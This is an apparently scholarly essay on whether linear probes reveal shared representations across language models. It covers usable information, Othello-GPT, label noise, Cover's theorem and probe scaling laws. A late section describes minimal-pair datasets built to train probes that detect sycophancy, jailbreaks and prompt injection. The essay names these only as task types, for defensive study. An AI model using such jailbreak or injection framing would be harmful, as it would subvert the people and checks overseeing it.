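A definition that suits this purpose appeared in the same year. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure information relative to a set $\mathcal V$ of predictors that an observer is able to use. They replace entropy with the lowest average loss that any predictor in the set can achieve:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid R)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[R](Y)\big],\qquad I_{\mathcal V}(R\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid R).$$

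The symbol $\varnothing$ means that the predictor receives no input, so it can only give each label a fixed probability. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. If $\mathcal V$ contains only logistic regressions, $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid R)$ is the loss that a linear probe would reach with unlimited training labels and no penalty on its weights. Usable information then measures linearly accessible information in bits rather than by accuracy. For numerical targets and linear predictors with a fixed spread, usable information equals the amount of the target's variance that the predictors explain.

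Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow through computation, so it can explain why a linear probe may do better on later layers even though those layers add no information about the input.

The smallest example uses two binary features, $a$ and $b$, with all four combinations equally likely. The label is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the features is 1.

| $a$ | $b$ | Product $ab$ | Label | $a+b-2ab$ |
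|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that one model's activations are $a$ and $b$, while another's are $a$, $b$ and $ab$. Both determine the label, so both have one bit of mutual information with it. In the second model, the weighted sum in the last column equals the label, so a linear probe is always right and the usable information is also one bit. In the first, the two positive cases have linear scores with the same sum as those of the two negative cases, whatever the weights. One pair of scores therefore lies inside the other or coincides with it, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. A well-chosen linear rule could still classify three of the four cases correctly, but logistic regression would not produce it, because its loss is lowest when every case gets a probability of one half.

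Linear probes on two models of the first kind would both score at chance, and probes on two models of the second kind would both score 100%, although all four models contain the same bit.

### Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on the moves of Othello games, is a real example with the same structure. In Othello, a move can turn over the opponent's discs, so a disc's colour depends on later moves as well as on who placed it. The moves determine the board exactly, so the ceiling the input sets on accuracy is 1.

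Garg compared two published linear probes for the state of each square. The first classified squares as black, white or empty and reached an accuracy of 0.74. This is lower than the 0.80 that Garg obtained from a record of who placed each disc, ignoring discs turned over later. The second used labels that Nanda and colleagues introduced in 2023, in which a disc is "mine" if it belongs to the player about to move and "theirs" otherwise. It reached 0.99, against a baseline of 0.81. The new labels removed almost all of the error, although the game and the information needed to label each square were the same.

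The XOR example shows why the labels matter so much. Suppose the model stores whether a disc belongs to the player to move and, separately, which colour is to move. The disc is then black if it belongs to the player to move and black is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and white is to move. A linear probe can't combine the two facts in this way. Garg's figures fit this account well. If the chance level of 0.46 is the share of squares that are empty, a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score 0.73. A nonlinear probe recovered 45% of the headroom on the black-and-white labels, so the activations held at least part of the information that the linear probe missed.

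Suppose a researcher trained several such models and probed them all for black, white and empty. If every model stored ownership relative to the player to move, the probes would all score near 0.74 because the labels wouldn't match how the models store the board. The shared score would nevertheless look like a limit of the dataset. Changing how the target is encoded is therefore an easy way to check any shared score, at least where there is a plausible alternative encoding.

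### Evidence that language models are alike

For language models, much of the evidence of similarity comes from how probe accuracy changes across layers. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained classifiers to predict a word's dictionary form and its inflection (tense, number and so on) from its activations. On English, they compared 19 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.1. Linear classifiers predicted inflection with 0.9 to 1.0 accuracy at nearly every layer of every model, and a small neural network did no better. Accuracy on the dictionary form was 0.8 to 1.0 in the first layers and then fell, though less for the neural network than for the linear classifier. They conclude that transformers organise linguistic information in similar ways despite large differences in size and training.

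Probe accuracy differs less between models at their best layers than at other layers. When probes predicted a word's dictionary form, accuracy fell from 0.9 to 0.3 across the layers of DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, but stayed fairly high in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. Comparing only the best layers misses this difference because they come early, where the vector still mostly reflects the word itself. This also makes it hard to tell how much the models' processing contributes to peak accuracy. English spelling often reveals both the dictionary form and the inflection, as in "walked", so a classifier given only the word might do as well as the probes on all 19 models.

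Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, probed six models for whether a sentence was in English, Spanish, Chinese, French or German. They used last-token activations and 5,000 training sentences per language. In their summary, accuracy is above 90% in every model, and linear and nonlinear probes differ by less than one point on average. Their detailed figures, averaged over layers and languages, include an exception.

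| Model | Linear probe (%) | Nonlinear probe (%) | Linear probe, last layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.2 | 96.0 | 99.8 |
| OpenMath2 8B | 95.5 | 95.6 | 97.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.2 | 94.8 | 98.8 |
| OpenR1 7B | 94.0 | 93.9 | 97.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 92.9 | 93.0 | 96.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 85.5 | 89.9 | 88.4 |

On five of the six models, the linear probes score within 3.3 points of each other and a nonlinear probe adds nothing. But these five models come from only two families, since OpenMath2 is a further-trained version of Llama 3.1 and OpenR1 comes from the Qwen family. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS, the largest model and the only one from a third family, the linear probe scores lower and a nonlinear probe gains 4.5 points. The difference is greatest for Chinese, where the linear probe averages 71.6% and the nonlinear one 80.1%. GPT-OSS therefore has information about the language that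 a linear probe doesn't recover.

Even the five-way tie is weak evidence for shared representations. A few common words are enough to identify any of these languages, so the lowest plausible accuracy must be close to 100%. The results do show that each model carries information about the language forward to the last token. Before the first layer, that token's vector contains nothing about the preceding words, and accuracy is about 20%, the same as guessing among five languages. After one layer, accuracy is at least 92.8% in every model.

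### Grammaticality in 25 models

The strongest evidence that linear access varies between models comes from Li and Kim, whose probes for grammaticality succeeded far more often in large models than in small ones. The smallest, a Pythia model, was an outlier. In every other model, the probes succeeded on at least 27 of the 67 datasets.

Li and Kim used a mass-mean probe, which is simpler than logistic regression. It averages the activations of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences separately, and uses the difference between the two averages as its only direction. They fitted it to 1,600 sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, and repeated this 100 times with different samples. They then tested it on BLiMP, a separate benchmark of 67 datasets that each target one kind of grammatical error.

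All 25 models assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence of a pair more often than chance. Li and Kim compared each model's score, the share of pairs in which it did this, with the share in which the probe rated the grammatical sentence higher. The probe's score ranged from 13.4 points below the model's to 6.9 points above it, and it improved relative to the model's as model size increased (the correlation with the logarithm of size was 0.79). So the small models hold some information about grammaticality that affects their output but is not linearly accessible to this probe.

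These results contradict the ties in peak accuracy less directly than they may seem to, because Li and Kim measured something different. They used only the last layer, without looking for a better one. The mass-mean direction also may not be the best linear direction, because it ignores how the activations vary within each class. Most importantly, the probe had to transfer from one collection of sentences to another, so the test measured whether a single direction works for many kinds of error.

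In a second experiment, Li and Kim fitted probes to one BLiMP dataset and tested them on 40, including held-out sentences from the training dataset. At the end of the sentence, accuracy averaged 6.6 points higher when the training and test data involved the same grammatical phenomenon. This advantage was largest in small and medium-sized models. Training and testing on the same phenomenon will therefore tend to raise smaller models' scores more and narrow the gap between models. Models can have similar peak accuracy on each dataset but differ in whether one linear direction works for all the datasets.

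### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues proposed a stronger version of this argument in 2024. Their Platonic representation hypothesis is that all capable models are converging on the same representation. They reported that the representations of language models and image models become more alike as the models improve, and suggested that both approach a shared statistical model of reality. If so, similar peak probe accuracy across language models would be unsurprising.

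*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that some of the evidence came from flawed measurements. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular measure of similarity, compares how two models arrange a set of inputs relative to each other. It should be zero for two unrelated models, but with $n$ inputs and vectors of length $d$ it grows roughly as $d/n$, so models with longer vectors look more similar. Researchers also tend to report the most similar pair of layers, which can make deeper models look more similar because they have more pairs to choose from.

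To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the data so that the two models' inputs no longer matched. They recalculated the best score over all layers after each shuffle, and counted only similarity above a level that the mismatched data rarely exceeded. They applied this to 204 pairs of a language model and an image model, using 1,024 captioned images. The correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with scale.

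The correction affected a local measure much less. This measure counts how many of an input's ten nearest neighbours in one model are also among its ten nearest in the other. Unrelated models would share only about 1% of neighbours in a sample of this size, whatever their width. The measure's correlation with capability stayed near 0.85 after the correction. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are becoming more similar in which inputs they place close together, but not in the distances between inputs or the overall arrangement.

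Neither result bears directly on linear probes. Stretching a model's activations a hundredfold in one direction can greatly change distances, neighbours and CKA. The best linear probe stays exactly as accurate, because it can shrink the corresponding weight to compensate (a penalty on the weights complicates this somewhat). Two models may therefore look different by these measures and still support equally accurate probes. Two models may also look similar by CKA and support probes of different accuracy, because CKA depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary most, and a label may depend on a direction that contributes almost nothing to it.

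Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that two representations with the same information about the input also have the same information about any label that the input determines. The converse is false, because two representations can hold the same information about the label and differ in everything else. Full convergence would therefore explain tied probe accuracies if a linear map also connected the models' activations, but tied accuracies are poor evidence of convergence.

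### Do the probes fail on the same examples?

Researchers can compare the probes' errors instead of whole representations. Two models' probes should tend to fail on the same examples if the models store a property in the same way, and on different examples if the probes are equally accurate but rely on different information.

Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the two probes' accuracies, and let $c$ be the share of test examples on which both are right or both are wrong. If their errors were independent, this share would be $c_0$ on average. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, gives the excess over chance as a fraction of the largest possible excess:

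$$\kappa=\frac{c-c_0}{1-c_0},\qquad c_0=a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2).$$

In the invented example with 120 test sentences, the probe on model A made 19 errors and the probe on model C made 16. If these errors were independent, both probes would be wrong on 2.5 sentences on average, and on six or more only about 2% of the time. If the probes instead share 12 errors, they agree on 109 sentences, so $c$ is 0.91. With $c_0$ at 0.75, $\kappa$ is 0.63.

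Sharing more errors than independence predicts is weak evidence, however, because some sentences are harder than others for any classifier, so almost any two competent probes will do it. Li and Subramani found that both linear and nonlinear classifiers did worst on word forms that were rare in the training data. Probes on different models could share such errors only because they learned from the same few examples. Fitting the two probes to separate sets of labelled examples removes this cause.

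The team also needs reference points to interpret the overlap in errors. It can get a low one by measuring how many errors a probe shares with a text classifier of similar accuracy, and a high one by comparing two probes on the same model, fitted to separate training sets. If probes on different models overlap as much as two probes on one model, the models are nearly interchangeable for this label. If they overlap no more than a probe and a text classifier do, the shared errors probably come from hard examples.

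### Shared errors from wrong labels

Wrong labels also produce shared errors, and can produce a great many. When a test label is wrong, every probe that correctly predicts the true label counts as mistaken. Suppose that 10% of the labels are wrong and two probes are each right about the true label 95% of the time, with completely unrelated mistakes. Each probe then disagrees with 14% of the recorded labels. The probability that both disagree with the same label is

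$$0.9\times0.05^2+0.1\times0.95^2\approx0.093.$$

That comes to about 11 shared errors in 120 sentences, with a $\kappa$ of 0.61. The invented result above is almost the same, with 12 shared errors and a $\kappa$ of 0.63. The overlap alone can't show whether the models share a weakness or were scored against the same bad labels.

Re-annotation can show whether the shared errors come from wrong labels or from a weakness the models have in common. It takes little work because only the 11 sentences with shared errors are in doubt. New annotators label them without seeing the old labels or the probes' predictions. The new labels should reverse nearly all of the old ones if wrong labels caused the overlap, and mostly confirm them if the models share a weakness. When annotators disagree about a sentence, its label is ambiguous, and the error again reflects the dataset more than the models.

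The team should also give the annotators sentences that both probes got right. Without them, the annotators may guess that every sentence is a suspected mistake, and correcting labels can only raise the probes' scores. The team can then recalculate $\kappa$ with the corrected labels. Any overlap that remains above the low reference point is evidence that the models represent the property in a similar way.

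### Does a second model add anything?

The other direct test joins the two models' activations into one long vector for each example and trains a probe on the result. If the models hold the same linearly accessible information, this probe should do no better than the better of the two separate ones. In the notation of usable information, the gain from adding model 2 to model 1 is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R_2\to Y\mid R_1)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid R_1)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid R_1,R_2).$$

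Almudévar and Ortega call two representations functionally similar for a label if this quantity is zero in both directions. Two models can reach the same peak accuracy without meeting this condition. Suppose each model holds a clue to a yes-or-no label, each clue is right 80% of the time, and the clues err independently. Probes on both models then reach 80% accuracy, although the models hold different information.

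Accuracy can fail to show this. When the clues agree, the label is almost certain, and when they disagree, the combined probe has to guess. The clues agree on the correct label in 64% of cases, and the probe guesses correctly in another 16%, so its accuracy is still 80%. But AUROC rises from 0.80 to 0.90, and usable information from 0.28 to 0.46 bits. Researchers who run this test should therefore compare losses or AUROC as well as accuracy.

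Almudévar and Ortega estimate functional similarity by model stitching, which trains a map from one model's activations to another's and then applies the second model's classifier. This would be uninformative for linear probes, because a linear map followed by a linear probe is just another linear probe on the first model. A map trained on the labels therefore succeeds whenever the first model's own probe is as good as the second's. Stitching would succeed in both directions for the models with independent clues. Joining the activations avoids this problem because the combined probe can use both clues at once.

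A clear gain from combining the models shows that the dataset did not limit the separate probes to their shared score, and that the models held different accessible information. The absence of a gain is harder to interpret, because combining two models can't raise the score if both have already reached the dataset's ceiling. Researchers should therefore compare the gain with the room left for improvement. In Garg's meta-analysis task, for example, the gain from adding the activations to the simple features fell from 0.58 on the original data to 0.31 on the new data because there was less room to improve.

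Having too few training labels can also hide a gain from joining two models. If each model has 3,584 activations, a probe on both has 7,168 inputs, and with 480 training labels it may do worse than either separate probe even if the models complement each other. BERT's result in Turkish shows that a representation with more information can perform worse in practice. One remedy is to fit a logistic regression, with only two weights and an offset, to the separate probes' scores on examples that weren't used to train either probe. As a control, the team can also join activations from two layers of model A, which adds a similar number of inputs. Any further gain from adding model B instead is then more likely to come from information that isn't linearly accessible in A.

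## The view that too few training labels make different models tie

Too few training labels can hide a difference between separate probes as well as a gain from joining two models. The team in the invented example has 480 training sentences. If one of its models produces 3,584 activations per token, the probe's 3,584 weights and offset must be fitted from 480 labels. The fitted probe won't be the best linear classifier, and the accuracy lost, $L_{\text{train}}$, can differ between models. If the loss is largest for the model with the most linearly accessible information, the probes may tie.

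### Why perfect training accuracy shows nothing

Suppose someone labels $n$ examples by tossing a coin. A 1965 theorem by Thomas Cover gives the exact probability that a linear classifier can reproduce those labels. It assumes that the examples' vectors are in general position, which means that for a classifier with $p$ weights, any $p$ of the vectors are linearly independent. Random vectors nearly always meet this condition.

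Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, had already derived the result, which rests on adding one point at a time. Let $C(n,p)$ be the number of labellings of $n$ points that a classifier with $p$ weights can separate. When a new point arrives, every separable labelling of the old points stays separable with at least one label for the new one. Both labels work if a separating boundary can pass exactly through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Making the boundary pass through a given point uses up one weight, so both labels work for $C(n,p-1)$ labellings. Therefore

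$$C(n+1,p)=C(n,p)+C(n,p-1),\qquad C(n,p)=2\sum_{k=0}^{p-1}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

The offset counts as a weight, so a probe on $d$ activations has $p=d+1$ weights. The four combinations of two binary features $a$ and $b$ have $C(4,3)=14$ separable labellings out of 16, and the two exceptions are XOR and its negation. Adding the product $ab$ as a third feature raises $p$ to 4, and all 16 become separable.

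Every labelling is separable when there are no more examples than weights, and exactly half are when there are twice as many examples as weights. A probe on 3,584 activations can therefore separate all labellings of up to 3,585 examples and half of those of 7,170. The separable share drops abruptly around 7,170 examples. Under the normal approximation that Orhan (2014) derives in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, it is nearly 100% at 6,800 examples and below 0.01% at 7,500.

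With 480 labels, a probe without a penalty can therefore reach 100% training accuracy on any property, even one assigned by coin toss. This is true for every model this wide, so a perfect training score gives no information about any of them.

Cover also considered new examples. With 480 labels and 3,585 weights, a 481st sentence can be given either label and the two classes remain separable. So for any new sentence, one probe with perfect training accuracy classifies it as positive and another classifies it as negative. Which probe the team gets depends on the fitting procedure. Cover notes that the analysis leaves out two things that help in practice: examples of the same class tend to cluster, and training procedures tend to place the boundary midway between the classes.

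In *Before the Choice*, for example, Sion (2026) trained probes on activations from the language model Gemma 4 31B to pick out particular states in small route-choosing puzzles. Each activation has 5,376 numbers. Four auxiliary probes scored between 80% and 93% on the training puzzles and between 24% and 31% on new ones. Choosing among six candidates at random would give 17%.

### How a better model can score the same

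The accuracy lost from having too few labels has a simple formula if the two classes are equally common and the activations in each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in all $d$ directions. Let $m$ be half the distance between the centres of the two classes. The best linear classifier puts its boundary halfway between the centres and has an accuracy of $\Phi(m)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

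The team doesn't know the centres, so it uses a mean-difference probe, like Li and Kim's mass-mean probe, with half the difference between the two class averages as its direction. With $n$ training labels, this estimate equals the true direction, of length $m$, plus a random error with variance $1/n$ along each of the $d$ axes. The errors are tiny individually, but their squares add up to about $d/n$. A new positive example then gets an average score of about $m^2$ with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{m^2+d/n}$, and so

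$$\text{accuracy}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{m^2}{\sqrt{m^2+d/n}}\right).$$

Take a narrow model with 1,024 activations and $m=1.5$, and a wide one with 8,192 activations and $m=2.25$.

| Training labels | Narrow model | Wide model |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.753 | 0.723 |
| 480 | 0.859 | 0.859 |
| 2,000 | 0.912 | 0.953 |
| 48,000 | 0.932 | 0.987 |
| Unlimited | 0.933 | 0.988 |

Both probes score about 0.86 with 480 labels, although with unlimited labels the probe on the wide model would make fewer than a fifth as many errors as the other. The exact tie depends on the numbers chosen, but the two accuracies stay within 2 points of each other from about 250 labels to about 850. Many annotated samples fall in that range, including the 500 labels Galatolo and Beloucif used for their preference probes.

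A shortage of labels doesn't always make models score alike. If both models had 4,096 activations but kept their values of $m$, their probes would score 0.753 and 0.915 with 480 labels. The gap would be 16 points, compared with 5.5 points if labels were unlimited, because a probe finds the right direction more easily when the classes are further apart. A shortage produces a tie only if the better model also needs more labels, or if every score is close to guessing. Larger models usually have wider activations, so this explanation suits comparisons between small and large models better than comparisons between models of the same width.

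*Theoretical Insights Into Multiclass Classification* (2020) reports that averaging, though crude, is the best possible method for balanced, normally distributed classes when width and sample size are both large and the direction between the class centres could be anything. In this setting, the lost accuracy is due to having too few labels, and a more sophisticated probe would not recover it.

### Effective width and the penalty

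The assumption that activations vary equally in every direction is unrealistic. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions than their width suggests, so the example exaggerates the effect. If the variance within each class is $\lambda_i$ along axis $i$ and $s^2$ along the line between the centres, the same derivation gives the same formula with $m$ measured in units of $s$ and $d$ replaced by an effective width,

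$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}{s^4}.$$

Suppose the wide model's activations have a variance of 1 along 30 axes and 0.01 along the other 8,162. If the line between the centres lies along one of the 30, the effective width is about 31, and a mean-difference probe with 480 labels scores 0.987. This is almost its limit, so the shortage of labels has little effect. The effective width can also exceed the actual width if the classes differ along an axis with little variance. A mean-difference probe then does very badly, and a probe that takes the variances into account does much better.

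*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) estimated the intrinsic dimension of one model's activations on deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning problems, and found values between 21 and 34. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on a possibly curved surface. A curved surface can extend in many more straight directions than that, so these values probably understate the number of directions a linear probe has to handle.

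Cover's theorem still applies when effective width is low, because an unpenalised probe can fit its training labels using the thousands of directions with little variance, provided it gives them large weights. The L2 penalty discourages large weights, so its strength affects how much accuracy the probe loses. *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (2020) found that for balanced normal clouds, strengthening the penalty always reduces the error of a least-squares probe and gradually turns the probe into the mean-difference probe. According to *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023), Mignacco and colleagues had earlier found that the best penalty is infinitely strong when the clouds are balanced but finite when one class is more common.

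No single penalty strength suits every model and dataset, so using the same one throughout may create or remove a tie between models. Researchers should choose the strength separately for each model, using examples outside the test set. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several other choices that affect a probe's accuracy, including the optimiser, early stopping and the data split.

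### Curves instead of single scores

A score at one sample size can't show whether two probes have reached their limits. In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) recommend plotting a loss-data curve. For each number of training labels $n$, the researcher fits the probe on many random samples of that size and plots the average held-out loss, $L(n)$. An ordinary probe score is one point on this curve. For a linear probe, the curve levels off as $n$ grows, at a loss that reflects the linearly accessible information. The area under the curve up to $n$ is the minimum description length, another common measure.

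Whitney and colleagues use a parity problem to show that which representation is better can depend on $n$. Each input is a string of $d$ bits, and its label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in a hidden subset are 1. One representation is the raw string, and the other is a single bit that equals the label except for random errors.

Suppose the strings have 100 bits and the single bit is wrong 10% of the time. A learner that copies the single bit is right 90% of the time, however many labels it has. With 90 labelled strings, a learner that uses the raw bits can do little better than guess, because many subsets still fit the data. Once it has 100 linearly independent strings, it can solve for the hidden subset exactly. With 110 random strings, the chance that it still can't is below one in 1,000. The ranking of the two learners therefore reverses between 90 and 110 labels.

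A linear probe cannot solve this problem from the raw bits, because the two-bit version is XOR, which is not linearly separable. This example needs a learner that can do arithmetic on bits, whereas the example with two normal clouds produces a reversal with an ordinary linear probe.

Whitney and colleagues then looked for reversals in real data, using small neural networks as probes. In one experiment, the probes recognised handwritten digits from three representations: the last hidden layer of a network trained on photographs, the raw pixels, and an eight-number code from a network trained to compress digits. In the other, they predicted parts of speech from the layers of ELMo. The table gives the loss with few labels (60 for digits, 461 for parts of speech) and with many (31,936 and 474,838), where lower is better. The last column gives the number of labels needed to reach a loss of 0.1.

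| Representation | Loss, few labels | Loss, many labels | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: photograph network | 0.88 | 0.05 | 3,395 |
| Digits: raw pixels | 1.54 | 0.10 | 31,936 |
| Digits: eight-number code | 0.70 | 0.13 | over 31,936 |
| Speech: ELMo layer 0 | 0.75 | 0.17 | over 474,838 |
| Speech: ELMo layer 1 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 237,967 |
| Speech: ELMo layer 2 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 474,838 |

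The eight-number code had the lowest loss with 60 labels and the highest with 31,936. Compression had left the probe very little to learn, but had also removed details that a probe with more labels could use. In the ELMo results, layers 0 and 1 nearly tied with 461 labels, at 0.01 apart, but with 474,838 labels the loss on layer 0 was more than twice that on layer 1. These layers belong to the same model, but a shortage of labels could hide a difference between two models in the same way.

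The last column is one of two measures that Whitney and colleagues propose. The researcher chooses a loss $\varepsilon$ that counts as solving the task. The $\varepsilon$ sample complexity is the number of labels the probe needs to get there,

$$\varepsilon\mathrm{SC}=\min\{n:L(n)\le\varepsilon\},$$

and the surplus description length adds up the excess loss along the way,

$$\mathrm{SDL}=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\max\big(0,\,L(n)-\varepsilon\big).$$

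For part-of-speech prediction with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the surplus description length was 2,765 for layer 1 and 7,070 for layer 2. It was at least 40,883 for layer 0, where the loss never fell to 0.1.

Both measures are useful when labels are scarce because they show when there are too few to compare layers. With only 461 labels, no layer reaches the target, so the researcher can report only that each needs more than 461, whereas an ordinary score would still have ranked the layers. Whitney and colleagues also stress that neither measure depends on dataset size, provided the dataset is large enough to reach the target.

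They do depend on the target, however. The rule works for accuracy as well as loss, and the formula for the two normal clouds gives these label counts:

| Target accuracy | Narrow model | Wide model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | about 210 | about 260 |
| 0.90 | about 1,230 | about 780 |
| 0.95 | never | about 1,860 |

The narrow model is better for a target of 0.80 and the wide one for 0.90. Fixing $\varepsilon$ instead of $n$ still requires a choice, but a target is easier to justify than the number of labels that happened to be available. For research benchmarks, Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw inputs and using its loss as the target. For a practical system, the target should come from the design requirements. Reporting the full curve removes the need to choose either $\varepsilon$ or $n$.

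### A pilot study that pointed the other way

*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) describes a reversal that affected a real study. Ghorbani studied motion models, not language models. These models turn a sentence into an animation of a moving person by removing noise in steps, and at every step the model estimates the finished motion. Ghorbani asked whether the model's activations predict the balance of the finished figure better than this estimate does.

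One predictor computed balance directly from the estimate and only rescaled a single number. The other was a linear probe on one layer's 512 activations. In a pilot with 64 prompts, 12 of them held out for testing, the single number explained 0.832 of the variance and the probe on the best layer explained 0.814. In the main study, with 250 prompts, the probe on the best layer explained 0.838 and the single number explained 0.783.

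To find out why, Ghorbani refitted both predictors on subsets of the larger dataset. The single number scored about 0.78 at every size. The probe scored 0.553 with 13 training prompts, 0.744 with 52, 0.798 with 100 and about 0.838 with all 200 or so. It overtook the single number somewhere between 52 and 100 prompts, and the pilot had trained on 52. The 12 test prompts were also too few to show which predictor was better. In three repetitions of the larger study with the pilot's split, the probe's score minus the single number's was −0.003, 0.022 and 0.049.

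The pilot's prompts had too little variety for a probe with 512 weights, even though there were 256 animations and thousands of labelled frames. Frames from the same prompt resemble each other, so the number of labels overstates how much the probe has to learn from. The same is true when researchers label several sentences from each document or several tokens from each sentence.

The result changed once with more labels and again with a better readout of the estimate. When Ghorbani applied carefully tuned predictors, some of them small neural networks, to both the estimate and the layer, the estimate scored 0.889 and the layer 0.863 with 200 training prompts. The estimate's lead had shrunk from 0.060 with 100 prompts to 0.026 with 200, so the layer might still catch up with more data. Ghorbani concludes that a lead is evidence about the model only if it persists as the data grow.

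The team with 480 training sentences can check this without new annotation by refitting each probe on random subsets of 120 and 240 sentences and measuring how quickly accuracy rises. In the example with the normal clouds, the probe on the wide model gains almost 14 points between 120 and 480 labels and the probe on the narrow one gains between 10 and 11, so their accuracy curves cross at 480. Flat curves would suggest that more labels of the same kind won't separate the models soon. A 3-point difference in gains is hard to detect with 120 test sentences, so the team should average over many random splits, although this removes only part of the error. Fitted scaling laws extrapolate such curves beyond the available labels.

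### Is needing fewer labels a merit?

Whitney and colleagues would not treat the loss from too few training labels as a flaw in the comparison, as the discussion so far has done. They hold that the best representation is the one from which a learner can solve the task most efficiently, because labels cost money. On this view, a model that pulls ahead only after thousands of labels is no better for a team that will never have more than 480, and the tie at 480 is a true result. The same reasoning applies to the two image models from Dubois and colleagues. Their probes nearly tied when trained on all the labels, but anyone with three images per class would strongly prefer the second model.

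The argument is sound for anyone choosing a model to build a probe on. It doesn't settle whether two models make a property equally accessible, which depends on the limit of the curve as labels increase. Whitney and colleagues allow that a score at a fixed size may be the right measure if no more data will ever arrive, and that the limit may be right if labels are free. A tie at 480 labels can therefore guide the choice of a model at that sample size, but it doesn't establish that the models represent the property equally well.

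Even for a single model, the accuracy of a probe trained on few labels can change while the linearly accessible information stays the same. Suppose the wide model's activations were three times as large along the line between the two centres and otherwise unchanged. The best linear classifier would still score 0.988, but the effective width would fall from 8,192 to about 100, and a mean-difference probe with 480 labels would score 0.986 instead of 0.859. With a few hundred labels, a probe's accuracy can depend mostly on how far the relevant direction stands out from the rest.

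## What happens to the ceiling when labels are added

If the dataset sets the ceiling, or if the models make the same information linearly accessible, probes on different models should level off at about the same score as training labels are added. If a shortage of labels caused the tie, the scores should keep rising and move apart. Wu and Wei tested this with probes on models of very different sizes, increasing the number of training labels from 32 to a million.

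### Why public datasets were not enough

Wu and Wei first tried 26 public safety datasets, whose labels mark text as, for example, toxic or an attempt to trick a chatbot. On many of them, AUROC either started near its ceiling or was still rising when the labels ran out. On 14 of the datasets, they could also test a classifier that uses only word counts. Its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 1.00, so much of the labeling could be predicted from word counts alone. With just 32 labels, probes on Qwen2.5 7B reached at least 0.90 on half of these 14 datasets, and with the most labels available, they reached about 0.90 or more on all of them. All 14 had fewer than 100,000 training labels. Data like this leave so little room for improvement that probes on different models almost inevitably reach similar scores.

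### Six datasets of near-identical pairs

Wu and Wei therefore built six datasets of minimal pairs, each with at least a million training examples. The two texts in a pair are identical except for the passage that determines the label.

| Task | What differs within a pair |
|---|---|
| Truth | One detail of a factual statement, such as the branch of the military in which someone served |
| Sycophancy | Whether the user's claim, with which the assistant agrees, is true or false |
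| Policy violation | The policy clause shown with the same piece of content |
| General harm | A few words that make a request harmful or harmless |
| Jailbreak | The same few words, inside a text written to make a chatbot comply |
| Prompt injection | The same few words, inside data that an AI agent reads, such as an e-mail |

The pairs leave fewer shortcuts but don't remove them all. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the requests for general harm, and certain words appeared more often on one side. Even after an editing pass, among about 520,000 pairs, 7,377 more had "never" only on the harmful side than had it only on the harmless side.

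The main experiments used 20 base models (models not further trained as chatbots) from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each model and task, Wu and Wei trained probes at ten label counts, using three random samples at each count. They scored every probe on 36,000 test examples, so luck in the choice of examples hardly affects the results. On the truth task, the test statements cover kinds of fact that are absent from the probes' training data.

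The comparison used two types of linear probe. The ordinary type reads the last token at a single layer. The other, called CC++, reads every token at every layer and outputs the highest smoothed score in the text. On Qwen2.5 7B, the ordinary probe has 3,584 weights and CC++ has 100,352.

### The two scaling laws

On truth judgement with a million labels, the error of the CC++ probe fell from 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 on the largest. When both axes are logarithmic, the seven Qwen2.5 models lie close to a straight line, which means that error follows a power law in the number of parameters $N$, counted in billions:

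$$E(N)=A\,N^{-\alpha},\qquad A=0.15,\quad \alpha=0.22.$$

$E(N)$ is the error floor for a model of size $N$, which is the error a probe on that model approaches when labels are plentiful. $A$ is the floor at 1 billion parameters, and each doubling of model size multiplies the floor by $2^{-0.22}$, or about 0.86.

The second law adds the number of training labels $D$. With no labels, a probe guesses and its error is 0.5. As labels accumulate, the error falls towards the error floor:

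$$E(N,D)=E(N)+\big(0.5-E(N)\big)\frac{B}{B+D\sqrt N},\qquad B=3{,}400.$$

The fraction is how much of the gap between guessing and the error floor remains. It equals one half when $D=B/\sqrt N$, so probes on larger models need fewer labels to close half the gap.

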